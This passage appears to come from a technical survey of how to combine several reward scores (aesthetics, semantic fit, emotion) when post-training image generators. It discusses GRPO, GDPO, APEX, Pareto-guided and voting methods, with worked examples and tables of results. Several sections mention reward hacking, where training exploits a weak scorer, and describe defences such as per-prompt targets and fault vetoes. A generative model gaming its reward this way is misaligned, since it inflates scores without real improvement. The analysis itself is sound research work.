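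*Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (Li and Chaturvedi, 2026) describes a test that avoids this problem. It takes texts with the same human score on the target quality and separates those whose other qualities are about as good from those whose other qualities are much better or worse. A judge that relies on the target quality alone should be equally accurate on both groups. When the target quality was the factual consistency of news summaries, accuracy differed between the groups by 5 to 6 points for a judge that checks one small claim at a time, and by 12 to 22 points for a general-purpose judge. The same split would work for pictures with human labels on every axis.

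Labels can also make two axes look more separate than they are, because random error pulls a correlation towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

Disagreement among raters can make two scores look more independent than they are. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) reports that, with loosely worded questions, agreement among raters was 0.07 for semantic fit and 0.18 for realism, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With more specific wording, agreement rose to 0.26 and 0.39. If we treat these figures as rough reliabilities, a true correlation of 0.8 between the two scores would appear as 0.09 with the loose wording and 0.25 with the specific wording. Averaging the scores of several raters for each picture reduces the problem.

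Both errors may affect the results of *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025). People's ratings of qualities such as aesthetics, anatomy and composition correlated strongly with their overall verdicts and, in several cases, with one another. GPT-4o's ratings of the separate qualities were almost unrelated to one another. Parthasarathy and colleagues take this as evidence that people and models judge images differently. But one person gave all seven ratings for each pair, so a halo effect could have strengthened the correlations between the human ratings. GPT-4o's aesthetic ratings had a correlation of only 0.38 with the human ones, so noise may explain some of the apparent independence of its ratings.

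### Shared encoders

The LAION predictor, CLIPScore, PickScore and HPS v2 all start from CLIP, and MPS derives every axis from a single CLIP encoder. A change to an image that no viewer would notice can shift its CLIP embedding and raise several of these scores at once. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence that an image has improved than agreement among scorers with different encoders.

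Liang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization*, trained SDXL with a scorer that began as a copy of PickScore. All four scores they reported went up.

| Score | Encoder | SDXL | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | CLIP | 21.95 | 23.06 |
| HPS v2 | CLIP | 26.95 | 31.80 |
| LAION aesthetic | CLIP | 5.95 | 6.36 |
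| ImageReward | BLIP | 0.54 | 1.08 |

Three of these four improvements are on metrics that share an encoder with the scorer used in training, so they aren't fully independent confirmation. The rise in ImageReward is the most convincing because BLIP is a different image-text network, but it doesn't show progress on every axis. Liang and colleagues say their method offers limited help with image-text fit, so the ImageReward improvement may mostly reflect better-looking pictures.

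A developer can test how much of the correlation between scores comes from a shared encoder by rebuilding one scorer on a different encoder with the same labels. If its correlation with the other scores drops sharply while its accuracy on human labels stays the same, much of the earlier correlation came from the shared encoder.

### Whether a gain is worth the same everywhere

In a weighted sum, an extra aesthetic point adds the same amount to the total for every picture. Decision theorists have worked out when people's preferences allow this. A group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest if people's ranking of options that differ only on that group stays the same whatever levels the other attributes are fixed at. If this holds for every group, the attributes are mutually preferentially independent.

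The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that, with at least three attributes that matter and preferences that are consistent and continuous, this condition is what makes an additive value possible:

value = v₁(aesthetics) + v₂(semantic fit) + v₃(emotion).

An additive value function over only two attributes requires a further condition. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa turned the theory into a practical method of questioning people in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). An interviewer could ask how much semantic fit a viewer would give up for one more aesthetic point when a picture has the right mood, then ask the same about pictures with the wrong mood. If the answers differ, no additive value function represents that viewer's preferences. A weighted sum also requires each v to be a straight line, so a rise from 5 to 6 on the aesthetic scorer must be worth as much as a rise from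 8 to 9.

A 2×2 test is a simple way to check whether the scores are independent. In this invented example, people rate how much they like each of four versions of a scene, from 1 to 10.

| | Joyful | Mournful |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid palette | 8 | 4 |
| Muted palette | 5 | 7 |

If the value were additive, switching from a muted to a vivid palette would have the same effect in both columns. Here it adds 3 points to the joyful scene and takes 3 from the mournful one. The interaction is

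8 + 7 − 5 − 4 = 6,

and an additive value requires 0.

An interaction sometimes comes only from the rating scale. Ratings of 8, 4, 4 and 2 have an interaction of 8 + 2 − 4 − 4 = 2, but it disappears if the developer takes logarithms. No rescaling that keeps the ratings in order can remove the interaction in the table, because the preferred palette reverses with the emotion and would still reverse after the rescaling.

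An additive formula fitted to these ratings is badly misleading. The best fit predicts 6.5 for both joyful pictures and 5.5 for both mournful ones. It gives palette a weight of zero, although changing the palette moves every rating by 3 points.

Redefining the aesthetic axis can solve the problem. If the scorer rates how well the palette suits the scene rather than how vivid it is, the aesthetic score accounts for the interaction. But a scorer that doesn't receive the prompt or the target emotion has to infer the intended mood from the picture.

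Additive value covers choices between pictures whose qualities are known. A generator is more like a lottery, since each request produces a random picture, and training maximises the average score. The average of a summed score ranks generators as people would only if people's preferences meet a stronger condition, additive independence. Under this condition, preferences depend only on how likely each result is on each axis, not on how results on different axes occur together.

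Suppose half of generator P's pictures are both beautiful and faithful to the prompt, and the other half are neither. Half of generator Q's pictures are beautiful but unfaithful, and the other half are faithful but ugly. Any weighted sum of the two scores gives both generators the same average. But someone who makes four pictures and keeps the best will get one with both qualities 94% of the time from P and never from Q. Keeney and Raiffa also describe a weaker condition under which values can be multiplied as well as added, which could favour P.

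### Whether the generator can move one axis alone

Xue and colleagues got opposite results for FLUX and Stable Diffusion v1.4, which suggests that control depends on the generator as well as the scorers. Emotion may be especially hard to isolate because changing a picture's mood can also change what it depicts, which is known as emotion–semantic drift.

The correlation between two scores on a model's ordinary outputs is a poor guide to whether they will rise together during training. If the correlation is 0.68, pictures chosen for being two standard deviations above average on one score should be about 1.4 standard deviations above average on the other. This prediction holds only for pictures from the distribution on which the correlation was measured, and training changes that distribution. For example, the aesthetic score may correlate with another score at first mainly because both fall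 when a picture is blurred or malformed. Once the model rarely makes such pictures, further training can raise the aesthetic score, perhaps through stronger colours, without raising the other.

One of Bansal and colleagues' comparison models shows how much scores can diverge. They trained SDXL with Diffusion-DPO on pairs of a preferred picture and a copy altered with AugMix, a standard alteration method. The table shows how often the trained model's picture scored higher than the original model's on each measure when each preferred picture had several altered copies.

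| Score | Wins against the original SDXL |
|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic, smaller CLIP encoder | 53.0% |
| LAION aesthetic, larger CLIP encoder | 35.4% |
| ImageReward | 30.0% |
| HPS v2 | 24.2% |
| PickScore | 15.0% |

Anyone who checked only the first score would have concluded that the training did no harm. The two versions of the aesthetic predictor differ by almost 18 points, even though they share a name and a family of encoders. The training didn't use any of these scorers directly, so scores can diverge without the model learning to exploit one of the scorers.

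*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Francesco Locatello and colleagues, 2019) showed that letting a model discover independent factors by itself and naming them afterwards can't work without built-in assumptions about the model and the data. Any set of independent hidden factors can be mixed completely in infinitely many ways that still produce exactly the same distribution of data.

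If aesthetics (a) and emotion (e) are independent factors that each follow a standard normal distribution, the mixtures (a + e)/√2 and (a − e)/√2 are also independent and follow the same distribution. Unlabelled pictures alone therefore can't distinguish the original factors from the mixtures. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random seed and the settings often mattered more than the method. Without labels, they could not reliably identify which models had separated the factors well.

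Labelled axes remove this ambiguity. If people rate aesthetics, the factor a predicts their ratings perfectly in the ideal case, while either mixture correlates with them at only 0.71. In a 2020 follow-up study, Locatello and colleagues found that labels for between 0.01% and 0.5% of the data were enough to choose good models. But labels only identify the directions people have named. If raters let a smile affect their aesthetic judgments, the labelled aesthetic direction will include some of the smile. Labels also don't ensure that the generator can move along one direction alone, which is why methods such as Jang and colleagues' train it to respond to each axis separately.

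### A test procedure

Before training, a developer can generate about a dozen pictures for each of several hundred prompts, using the model they plan to train. They should subtract each prompt's average from its scores, so that easy prompts don't create a correlation, and analyse joyful and mournful targets separately. The next step is a partial correlation, which removes what two scores share with a third measurement such as blur:

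partial correlation of A and B = (r_AB − r_AC·r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²)).

If the aesthetic and emotional scores correlate at 0.65, and each correlates at 0.7 with sharpness, their partial correlation controlling for sharpness is 0.31, so sharpness accounts for about half of the apparent link.

The third measurement must not be an overall preference score, because controlling for one can make two unrelated axes look like perfect opposites. If aesthetics and semantic fit are unrelated and the overall score is their sum, each has a correlation of 0.71 with the total, and the formula gives a partial correlation of −1 between the two. This happens because, among pictures with the same total, a higher score on one axis always means a lower score on the other.

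The next step is a swap test, in which the developer changes one property of a picture, such as the expression or the palette, keeps everything else the same, and records every score. People should also rate the pictures, with each person seeing only one version so that they don't guess the purpose, as in the experiments with beauty filters and smiles. If a smile raises the aesthetic score much more than it raises people's beauty ratings, the scorer is counting emotion as beauty.

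An even easier test is to keep the picture and change the prompt. If "a red cube" becomes "a blue cube", the semantic score should fall and the aesthetic score should hardly change. HPS v2 could easily fail this test as an aesthetic scorer, because it compares the picture with the prompt.

Four matched versions of a picture also allow the 2×2 test. If 25 people rate each version and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the interaction is 0.6. An interaction of 6 would be easy to detect, but detecting an interaction of 1 would take more raters.

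The last test is to train a separate small adapter on each scorer, starting from the same model, and record all the scores each time. This invented table shows what the results might look like, in standard deviations of the original model's scores.

| Trained on | Aesthetics | Semantic fit | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics | +1.0 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| Semantic fit | 0.0 | +1.0 | −0.1 |
| Emotion | −0.2 | −0.6 | +1.0 |

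If training on each score changed only that score, every entry off the diagonal would be zero. Here, training for aesthetics reduces semantic fit, but training for semantic fit doesn't affect aesthetics. A correlation can't show this difference because it is the same in both directions. The developer should also include held-out scorers that use other encoders, as well as a sample of human ratings. The measurements should be repeated at several points in training, since a side effect too small to notice after 100 steps may be serious after 1,000.

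## Combining the scores into one training signal

Training requires one number per image, and the simplest way to combine several scores is a weighted sum. With equal weights, image A of the melancholy playground gets 6.8 + 0.60 − 1.0 = 6.40, C gets 5.65 and B gets 4.70. The three totals have a mean of 5.58 and a standard deviation of 0.70, so GRPO's advantages are +1.17 for A, +0.10 for C and −1.27 for B. Training then makes B much less likely, although B matches the prompt best.

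### Scale and spread as hidden weights

With equal weights, the axis whose scores vary most has the most influence on the total. Within this group the emotion scores have a standard deviation of 0.80, the aesthetic scores 0.57 and the semantic scores only 0.12, because semantic fit runs from 0 to 1. Equal weights therefore have the same effect as rescaling all three scores to the same standard deviation and then weighting emotion at 54%, aesthetics at 38% and semantic fit at 8%.

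Changing the units of one score can change the ranking. If the emotion scorer measured distance in units ten times as large, its scores would be −0.10, −0.24 and −0.05. The sums would become 7.30 for A, 6.86 for B and 6.10 for C, so B would move ahead of C even though the pictures and the judgments about them had not changed.

Setting the weights by hand is also delicate. With the other two weights left at 1, A has the highest total when the semantic weight is below 6, C when it is between 6 and about 7.3, and B when it is higher.

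The usual remedy is to normalise each axis's scores within the group before adding them, as *DanceGRPO* (Xue et al.) does with its two scorers. All figures in the table are rounded.

| Image | Advantage from the raw sum | Aesthetics, normalised | Semantic fit, normalised | Emotion, normalised | Sum of the normalised scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.17 | +1.16 | −1.22 | +0.37 | +0.31 |
| B | −1.27 | +0.12 | +1.22 | −1.37 | −0.03 |
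| C | +0.10 | −1.28 | 0.00 | +0.99 | −0.28 |

B and C swap ranks. Each image now does well on one score and poorly on another, and the three combined scores are closer together, to the point of being nearly equal.

Spread also affects the size of the updates. The variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances and covariances of its parts, and GRPO divides by the square root of that total. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a paper on language models, gives an example with three rewards. The reward with the largest scale supplies 91.1% of the total, even though the other two are almost perfectly correlated. The paper's method replaces each covariance with a correlation, which has no units.

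However, CorrGRPO leaves the raw sum in the numerator, so it never changes which output ranks first. For the playground, it would keep the order A, C, B and give advantages of +3.35, +0.27 and −3.62. These are very large because the three axes conflict, bringing the sum of the correlations close to zero. A group with this much conflict would get an unusually strong update, which is hard to justify.

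### Normalising each axis: GDPO

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, turned per-axis normalisation into a general method for language models. It has three steps. The program first normalises each reward within the group of answers to one prompt. It then multiplies the results by the developer's weights and adds them:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ.

Finally, it normalises these sums across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding another reward doesn't make the updates larger. Without this step, training occasionally failed to converge.

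Their motivating example has two answers and two requirements, each worth one point. Suppose the first answer meets neither requirement. If the second meets one, GRPO gives the pair advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the second meets both, GRPO gives exactly the same advantages, because dividing by the spread removes the difference in size. GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second. (These figures use n − 1 in the standard deviation, whereas the playground figures use n.)

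*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, extends the point to continuous scores. If a program adds the scores before normalising them, any two outputs with the same weighted sum get the same advantage. A playground image with scores of 6.5, 0.90 and −1.0 would tie with A at 6.40, although its aesthetic score is only 0.3 lower and it matches the prompt as well as B does. Normalising each score separately would generally give the two images different advantages.

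Even with GDPO, normalisation doesn't separate outputs that are good at different things when the gains and losses are the same size. In another example from the paper, three answers each earn one point, the first two for one requirement and the third for the other. Each reward gives non-zero advantages, but the two sets are exact opposites, so with equal weights they add up to zero, although Liu and colleagues say that GDPO gives non-zero advantages here.

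The table compares GRPO and GDPO on three of the paper's tasks. Each task combines a reward for correct answers with a reward for something else, such as using the right format or staying within a length limit.

| Task and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
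| AIME maths problems, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Answers over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| Codeforces programming, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Tests passed | 46.5% | 69.5% | 69.4% |
| | Answers over the length limit | 82.8% | 16.9% | 13.6% |
| | Programs with errors | 27.8% | 2.5% | 1.8% |

GDPO does better on almost every line, though often only slightly. GRPO was slightly more accurate on some other maths tests with larger models. Hu and colleagues later ran both methods on programming problems with seven rewards. Average accuracy differed by at most 0.2 points at three of the four model sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at the largest.

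*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that GDPO is still a form of implicit weighting. This is correct, because dividing by the spread amounts to choosing new weights for every prompt. In the playground group, an extra 0.1 of semantic fit adds about 0.8 to the normalised sum, but it would add only about 0.3 in a group whose semantic scores had a standard deviation of 0.30. The relative weights of the axes thus depend on which pictures the generator happened to make.

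### When the outputs barely differ

A more practical weakness of per-axis normalisation is that it can amplify noise in a scorer. Suppose three images for a simple prompt have semantic scores of 0.750, 0.751 and 0.752. After normalisation they become −1.22, 0 and +1.22, exactly as if they had been 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. A difference of 0.001 is almost certainly noise, yet it now has as much influence as a real difference in another group. In a raw sum, it would have been negligible next to the aesthetic scores.

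*RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, derives how fast this gets worse. For a given prompt, the lowest possible noise in GRPO's update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so cutting the variance to a tenth raises that minimum tenfold. The proof covers a single reward. GDPO divides by the spread of each axis separately, so the same problem should arise on any axis where the outputs' scores barely differ, even if they differ widely on the others.

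For text-to-image models, *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) shows that the division can greatly overstate advantages and argues that this adds to the risk of reward hacking. It suggests removing prompts whose images all score about the same, or leaving out the division. With several axes, leaving it out brings the hidden weights back. When Liu and colleagues dropped the division from GRPO in the tool-calling task, the model scored 0% on the required format.

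Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026) defend GDPO on this point in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*. They say that the small constant ε, which implementations add to the standard deviation, stabilises an axis that is nearly constant. This depends on the size of ε. In the example above, where the standard deviation is 0.0008, an ε of 0.0001 only reduces the outer values from 1.22 to 1.09, while an ε of 0.01 reduces them to 0.09. When the scores really do differ, ranging from 0.60 to 0.90, an ε of 0.01 leaves the outer values almost unchanged at 1.13. A developer could set ε separately for each axis, at about the amount by which the scorer's output varies between pictures that people can't tell apart.

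### Weights that change during training: APEX

*APEX* (2026) trains an image model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on four rewards: the accuracy of text in the image, PickScore, DeQA for image quality and the LAION aesthetic score. Text accuracy varies far more between images than the other three rewards. When the rewards were simply added together, it kept dominating the updates even after it had stopped improving, which the paper calls "variance hijacking".

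The first of the method's two components normalises each reward within the group, adds the results using the current weights, and then normalises the total within the group again. GDPO does this second normalisation across the whole batch instead. In the playground example, normalising the total within the group would stretch the near-tie of +0.31, −0.03 and −0.28 to +1.28, −0.11 and −1.17. GDPO would keep this group's update small compared with those of groups in which one image is clearly best, which seems a better way to handle a near-tie.

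The second component recalculates the weights during training. Each reward gets a priority, the product of three factors:

- its share of the total gradient length, which measures how strongly the network would change to raise that reward
- a conflict factor, which falls below 1 when raising that reward would lower others
- a need factor, which rises from 1 towards 2 the further the reward is below an estimated ceiling.

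A softmax function then turns the priorities into weights that add up to 1. In practice, the weights can't move far. Suppose text accuracy has 55% of the gradient length and the other three rewards have 15% each, with no conflicts and need factors of 1.1 for text and 1.4 for the others. The weights would move from 25% each to 33% for text and 22% for each of the others, which favours text even though it has the lowest need factor.

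| Model | Text accuracy | PickScore | DeQA | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.59 | 21.72 | 4.07 | 5.39 |
| Trained on text accuracy only | 0.92 | 22.44 | 4.06 | 5.32 |
| Trained on PickScore only | 0.69 | 23.53 | 4.22 | 5.92 |
| Equal fixed weights | 0.88 | 22.62 | 4.24 | 5.51 |
| APEX | 0.83 | 23.03 | 4.42 | 5.92 |

APEX improves on fixed weights in three columns but loses some text accuracy, so neither model dominates the other. The paper compares them by hypervolume, the volume of the region of score space that a model or set of models dominates, measured from a reference point. For a single model compared with the original, this is the product of its four gains. APEX's product is 10.9 times that of fixed weights, mostly because fixed weights gained so little on aesthetics (0.12 against 0.53). With ten checkpoints from each training run, the ratio was 3.2. Multiplying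 the gains favors models with balanced improvements, but one very small gain can make the ratio look enormous.

By the same measure, training on PickScore alone also beat the equal-weight sum, scoring 1.11 against 0.41. Adding three more rewards without adjusting for their spread made the overall result worse.

The baseline adds raw scores, so it differs from the full method in both normalisation and weighting. In the ablations, removing the normalisation left the three visual scores stagnant, while removing any one of the three weighting factors reduced the hypervolume by 10 to 15%. Most of the gain probably came from the normalisation, though each configuration was trained only once.

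### What a weighted sum can't reach

Even with perfectly calibrated scores, there can be good options that no choice of weights will give the highest weighted sum. Take three images with scores on two axes of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). If the first axis has weight w and the second 1 − w, the totals are w, 1 − w and 0.45. One of the first two totals is always at least 0.5, so the balanced image never has the highest total. It is still on the Pareto front, because neither of the other images scores at least as high on both axes.

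The balanced image loses because it is below the straight line that joins the other two. At (0.55, 0.55) it would be above the line and would win for any w between 0.45 and 0.55. A weighted sum can select only points where the front bulges outward. Every image in the playground group can win with suitable weights, so this limit excludes none of them.

A generator can also achieve a good average on both scores by mixing images that each do well on only one. If half of its images score (1, 0) and half score (0, 1), its average is (0.5, 0.5), which is higher than the balanced image on both scores.

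A KL penalty softens this effect, but less so as its weight β shrinks. Suppose the starting model makes the three images equally often and the two weights are equal. In the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, the balanced image then makes up 23% of the output at β = 0.1, but only 0.3% at β = 0.01.

### Minimum and threshold rules

If each image's reward is its lowest score, the balanced image wins, because the three images above get 0, 0 and 0.45. Mixing doesn't help under this rule, because the minimum is taken for each image before averaging. But the scores must share a scale. In the playground example, only the emotion score is negative, so it is always the lowest raw score and the other two have no effect. With normalised scores, the minimum is −1.22 for A, −1.28 for C and −1.37 for B. This is the same order as the raw sum gives, but the values are very close together.

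The minimum also depends only on the worst score. It ranks (0.45, 0.45) above (0.44, 1.00), although almost anyone would accept a loss of 0.01 on one axis for a gain of 0.55 on the other. Noise in the worst score can also decide the result, since no other score counts.

A threshold rule is less extreme. It requires an adequate score on one axis before another axis counts:

emotion counts only if semantic fit ≥ t, and otherwise its reward is 0.

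Liu and colleagues tested such a rule on maths problems, giving a short answer its point for length only if it was also correct. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model with GDPO, accuracy on AIME was 57.7% with the rule and 53.1% without it, compared with 55.4% before training. The rule also raised the share of answers over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. Halving the weight on length had barely changed that share, because the model still learned to keep answers short, which was much easier than getting them right.

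The difference in difficulty probably matters for images too. A model can learn to produce stronger colours more easily than the correct number of chairs, so it may improve the aesthetic score first even if that score has a small weight. Under a threshold rule, the model gets no reward for stronger colours until the number of chairs is correct.

The formula can reward the wrong images when scores are negative. In the playground, a threshold of 0.7 on semantic fit excludes image A, which changes its emotion reward from −1.0 to 0. Because 0 is a perfect emotion score, the rule would reward A for failing the semantic threshold. The developer has to shift the scale first so that zero is the worst score.

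A threshold of 0.70 also gives full credit to an image scoring 0.70 and none to one scoring 0.69. If no image in a group passes, the second axis gives no signal. Both problems are reasons to start with a low threshold. Developers can then set the final value based on how much over-optimisation they measure.

### A target front for each prompt

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, argue that using one target score for all prompts is a cause of reward hacking. The highest score a good image can reach differs between prompts. If training keeps pushing every image towards the same high score, images for some prompts can reach it only by exploiting the scorer.

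Their method therefore sets a separate target for each prompt. Before training, the generator makes 50 images per prompt, and the program saves the score vectors that lie on the Pareto front. During training, the program takes new images that fall short of this front and matches their score vectors to points on it, using optimal transport to find the matching with the smallest total squared distance. This total is the loss, which the program reduces by passing gradients through the scorers into the last two denoising steps.

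In a later stage, each image is matched only to images in the current group that dominate it. Suppose a fourth playground image scores 6.0, 0.60 and −1.2. Only A dominates it, so training would move it towards A. A, B and C would stay where they are, because none dominates another. The method improves images that are worse in every respect without ranking beauty, fidelity and mood against each other. Scale still matters, because a score with a wide spread contributes more to the squared distance.

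Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo with four scorers: CLIP, HPS and two newer preference scorers called ICT and HP. On two sets of human choices, ICT and HP predicted the preferred image 88% of the time, HPS 73% and CLIP 60%. A vision-language model checked for signs that training had begun to exploit a weak scorer, and dropped that scorer if it found any.

They also introduce the joint domination rate, the share of images that beat the original model's image on every score, and the joint collapse rate, the share that lose to it on every score. A few images that improve enormously on one score can raise an average, but not the joint domination rate.

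| Training | Better on ICT and HP | Better on all four | Worse on all four | Wins on CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP only | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% | 44.3% |
| Weighted sum, best of four settings | 29.5% | 13.4% | 2.6% | 47.4% |
| Pareto-guided optimal transport | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% | 43.6% |

The weighted-sum row reports the best figure in each column across different settings, so no single setting achieved all of them. The new method still beats that row on the three joint measures. But only about one image in six improved on all four scores, and images scored lower than the original model's on CLIP more often than higher. Most of the improvement was on ICT and HP, the two scorers that the system kept.

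Ten people also compared images and preferred the new method's to the original model's in 76% of cases, to those from a weighted sum in 80%, and to those from HP-only training in 61%. Ba and colleagues used 300 prompts, but all seven win rates they report are multiples of 1/93, so each may rest on far fewer than 300 comparisons. If the number was 93, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, and the 61% against HP-only training is only just distinguishable from an even split.

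### Choosing training pairs: calibrated win rates and frontiers

DPO needs a winner and a loser instead of a number, so a developer can combine the scores when choosing the pairs. Lee, Li and colleagues, in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, call their method CaPO. It begins by replacing each raw score with a win rate. For N images made for one prompt,

win rate of image i = average over the other images j of σ( r(i) − r(j) ),

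which is the Bradley-Terry estimate of how often image i would beat another image from the same model. Every axis then runs from 0 to 1.

This removes the hidden weights only if the raw scores already follow the Bradley-Terry scale. Applying the formula directly to the playground gives average win rates of 0.59 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.41 for B, the same order as the raw sum. Semantic fit again has little influence, because differences of 0.3 or less produce win rates between 0.44 and 0.56. If the semantic scorer used a scale from 0 to 10, the averages would be 0.52 for B, 0.50 for C and 0.48 for A, reversing the order. Lee and colleagues had to rescale two of their three scorers, VQAScore and VILA, because the choice of scale determines how much each axis counts.

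The second part of the method selects pairs from 16 images per prompt. The program takes winners from the upper frontier, which is the Pareto front, and losers from the lower frontier, which contains the images that dominate no other. It discards any image that is on both. In the playground group, all three images are on both frontiers, so the method would produce no pairs, which is reasonable when no image is clearly better than another.

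CaPO still uses a weighted sum in its loss, which trains the model to match the difference between the two images' average win rates, with equal weight for each axis. An image can be on the upper frontier because of one excellent score and still have a lower average than the loser in its pair. In that case, the loss trains the model toward the image labeled as the loser.

Lee and colleagues compared this selection with pairing the images with the highest and lowest sums, and with merging three models, each trained on one score. The table shows how often each trained model beat the original according to the three scorers used in training.

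| Generator and method | MPS (overall) | VQAScore (semantic fit) | VILA (aesthetics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, highest and lowest sum | 61.2% | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| SDXL, merged models | 59.4% | 52.8% | 77.6% |
| SDXL, frontiers | 61.2% | 54.6% | 79.2% |
| SD3 Medium, highest and lowest sum | 57.8% | 54.3% | 57.0% |
| SD3 Medium, merged models | 59.4% | 54.9% | 67.6% |
| SD3 Medium, frontiers | 59.0% | 55.7% | 69.3% |

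Frontier selection matches or beats the sum in every case, and its largest gain is on aesthetics for SD3 Medium. Its advantage over merging is small. Training also raised accuracy on GenEval from 0.55 to 0.59 for SDXL and from 0.68 to 0.71 for SD3 Medium. None of the three scorers uses GenEval, so at least part of the improvement extends beyond the scores used in training.

### Majority votes and cycles

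*BalancedDPO* (Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of scale by using votes. HPS, CLIP, PickScore and the LAION aesthetic predictor each vote for one of two images, and the image with more votes becomes the winner in an otherwise ordinary DPO pair. Its code also replaces the reference model with the current one every 100 steps. If the vote is tied 2–2, the paper's formula gives the pair no influence, but its description makes the second image the winner.

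The table shows how often the trained model beat Stable Diffusion 1.5, again according to the scorers that supplied the votes.

| Labels from | HPS | CLIP | PickScore | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 85.2% | 78.5% | 64.3% | 69.4% |
| Sum of normalised scores | 84.3% | 42.5% | 60.3% | 62.2% |
| Sum of raw scores | 69.7% | 31.7% | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| CLIP only | 11.5% | 57.9% | 58.9% | 63.3% |
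| PickScore only | 80.5% | 58.3% | 43.8% | 47.8% |

The raw sum does badly, probably because aesthetic scores of about 4.4 vary more than CLIP scores of about 0.3. The vote does best on every measure, but some of its lead may come from chance or the training settings rather than the labels, because training on a single score didn't raise that score as reliably as it should. The model trained on PickScore alone did worse than the original on PickScore, and the one trained on CLIP alone did much worse on CLIP than the one trained on votes.

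Voting has a deeper problem, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. The playground images show it.

| Pair | Aesthetics | Semantic fit | Emotion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | A | A wins 2–1 |
| B and C | B | B | C | B wins 2–1 |
| C and A | A | C | C | C wins 2–1 |

If image A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, no ranking agrees with all three results. Tamboli and colleagues point out that the result for a pair doesn't depend on which other images exist, but this also means that nothing makes the results consistent with one another.

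If the training data contains all three pairs (A over B, B over C and C over A), DPO's loss is lowest when the three implied scores are equal, so the pairs cancel out. If it contains only the first two, the model learns to rank A above B and B above C. The ranking then depends on which pairs were selected, and a developer who never checks for cycles won't notice. Weighting the votes doesn't prevent cycles unless one axis has more than half the total weight, and that axis then decides every comparison.

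Another option is to use only the order of the images on each axis. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method called GOPO that does this for a single reward, on the grounds that a scorer trained on comparisons can be trusted only for its ranking. If the best image on each axis gets 3 points, the second 2 and the worst 1, A gets 3 + 1 + 2, B gets 2 + 3 + 1 and C gets 1 + 2 + 3. Each totals 6 points, so all three have an advantage of zero. Only the sizes of the score differences can separate these images, and those sizes depend on how each score is scaled.

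The Bradley-Terry model gives each image one score, so it can't represent cyclic preferences. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, accept that preferences may be cyclic and treat training as a game in which the model tries to make images that people prefer to those of an earlier version of itself. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a model that no other model would beat more than half the time.

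Ignoring the KL penalty, the equilibrium for the playground cycle is to make A, B and C equally often, as in rock-paper-scissors. Users would then get a variety of one-sided images, which may be a fair response to disagreement among people but doesn't help a single user get a balanced image. Hu, Bai and colleagues trained on human choices from the Pick-a-Pic dataset, so their experiments don't test the method on conflicts between scorers. Their loss is also close to DPO's, because calculating the exact target would take too many comparisons.

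### A published recipe for current image models

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, give the full reward mix for two recent generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4. Most of the team works at Arena, a company that runs a public site where people choose between images from two unnamed models. The mix has three parts:

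reward = preference + faithfulness + g × constraints.

The preference scorer was trained on about 5 million votes from the site. For faithfulness, a vision-language model answers a checklist of questions about what the prompt asks for, and the score is the share answered "yes". The constraint score comes from a second checklist about things that shouldn't be in the picture. The program normalises each score separately and gives all three a weight of 1.

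It takes the mean and spread from the whole batch instead of from the images for one prompt. Small differences in faithfulness between a prompt's images then have little effect on how those images compare, which avoids the noise problem in GDPO.

The factor g is a gate that turns the constraint score on or off depending on the prompt, which a fixed sum can't do. A language model labels each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and g is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for the rest. Someone who asks for a country road in an Impressionist style probably won't mind added flowers, so the constraint score doesn't apply. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts without seeing the model's labels, and their labels matched the model's on whether a prompt was strict in 89.5% of cases.

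The recipe also includes a veto. Training on the preference scorer can lead to unrequested garbled text or photographic realism in a picture that should be a cartoon. When a detector finds such a fault, the program reduces a positive preference score to zero and leaves a negative one unchanged. For example, a normalised score of +1.5 would become 0, while −0.5 would stay at −0.5. The model gets no bonus for avoiding the fault, so it can't raise its reward just by passing the detector's check.

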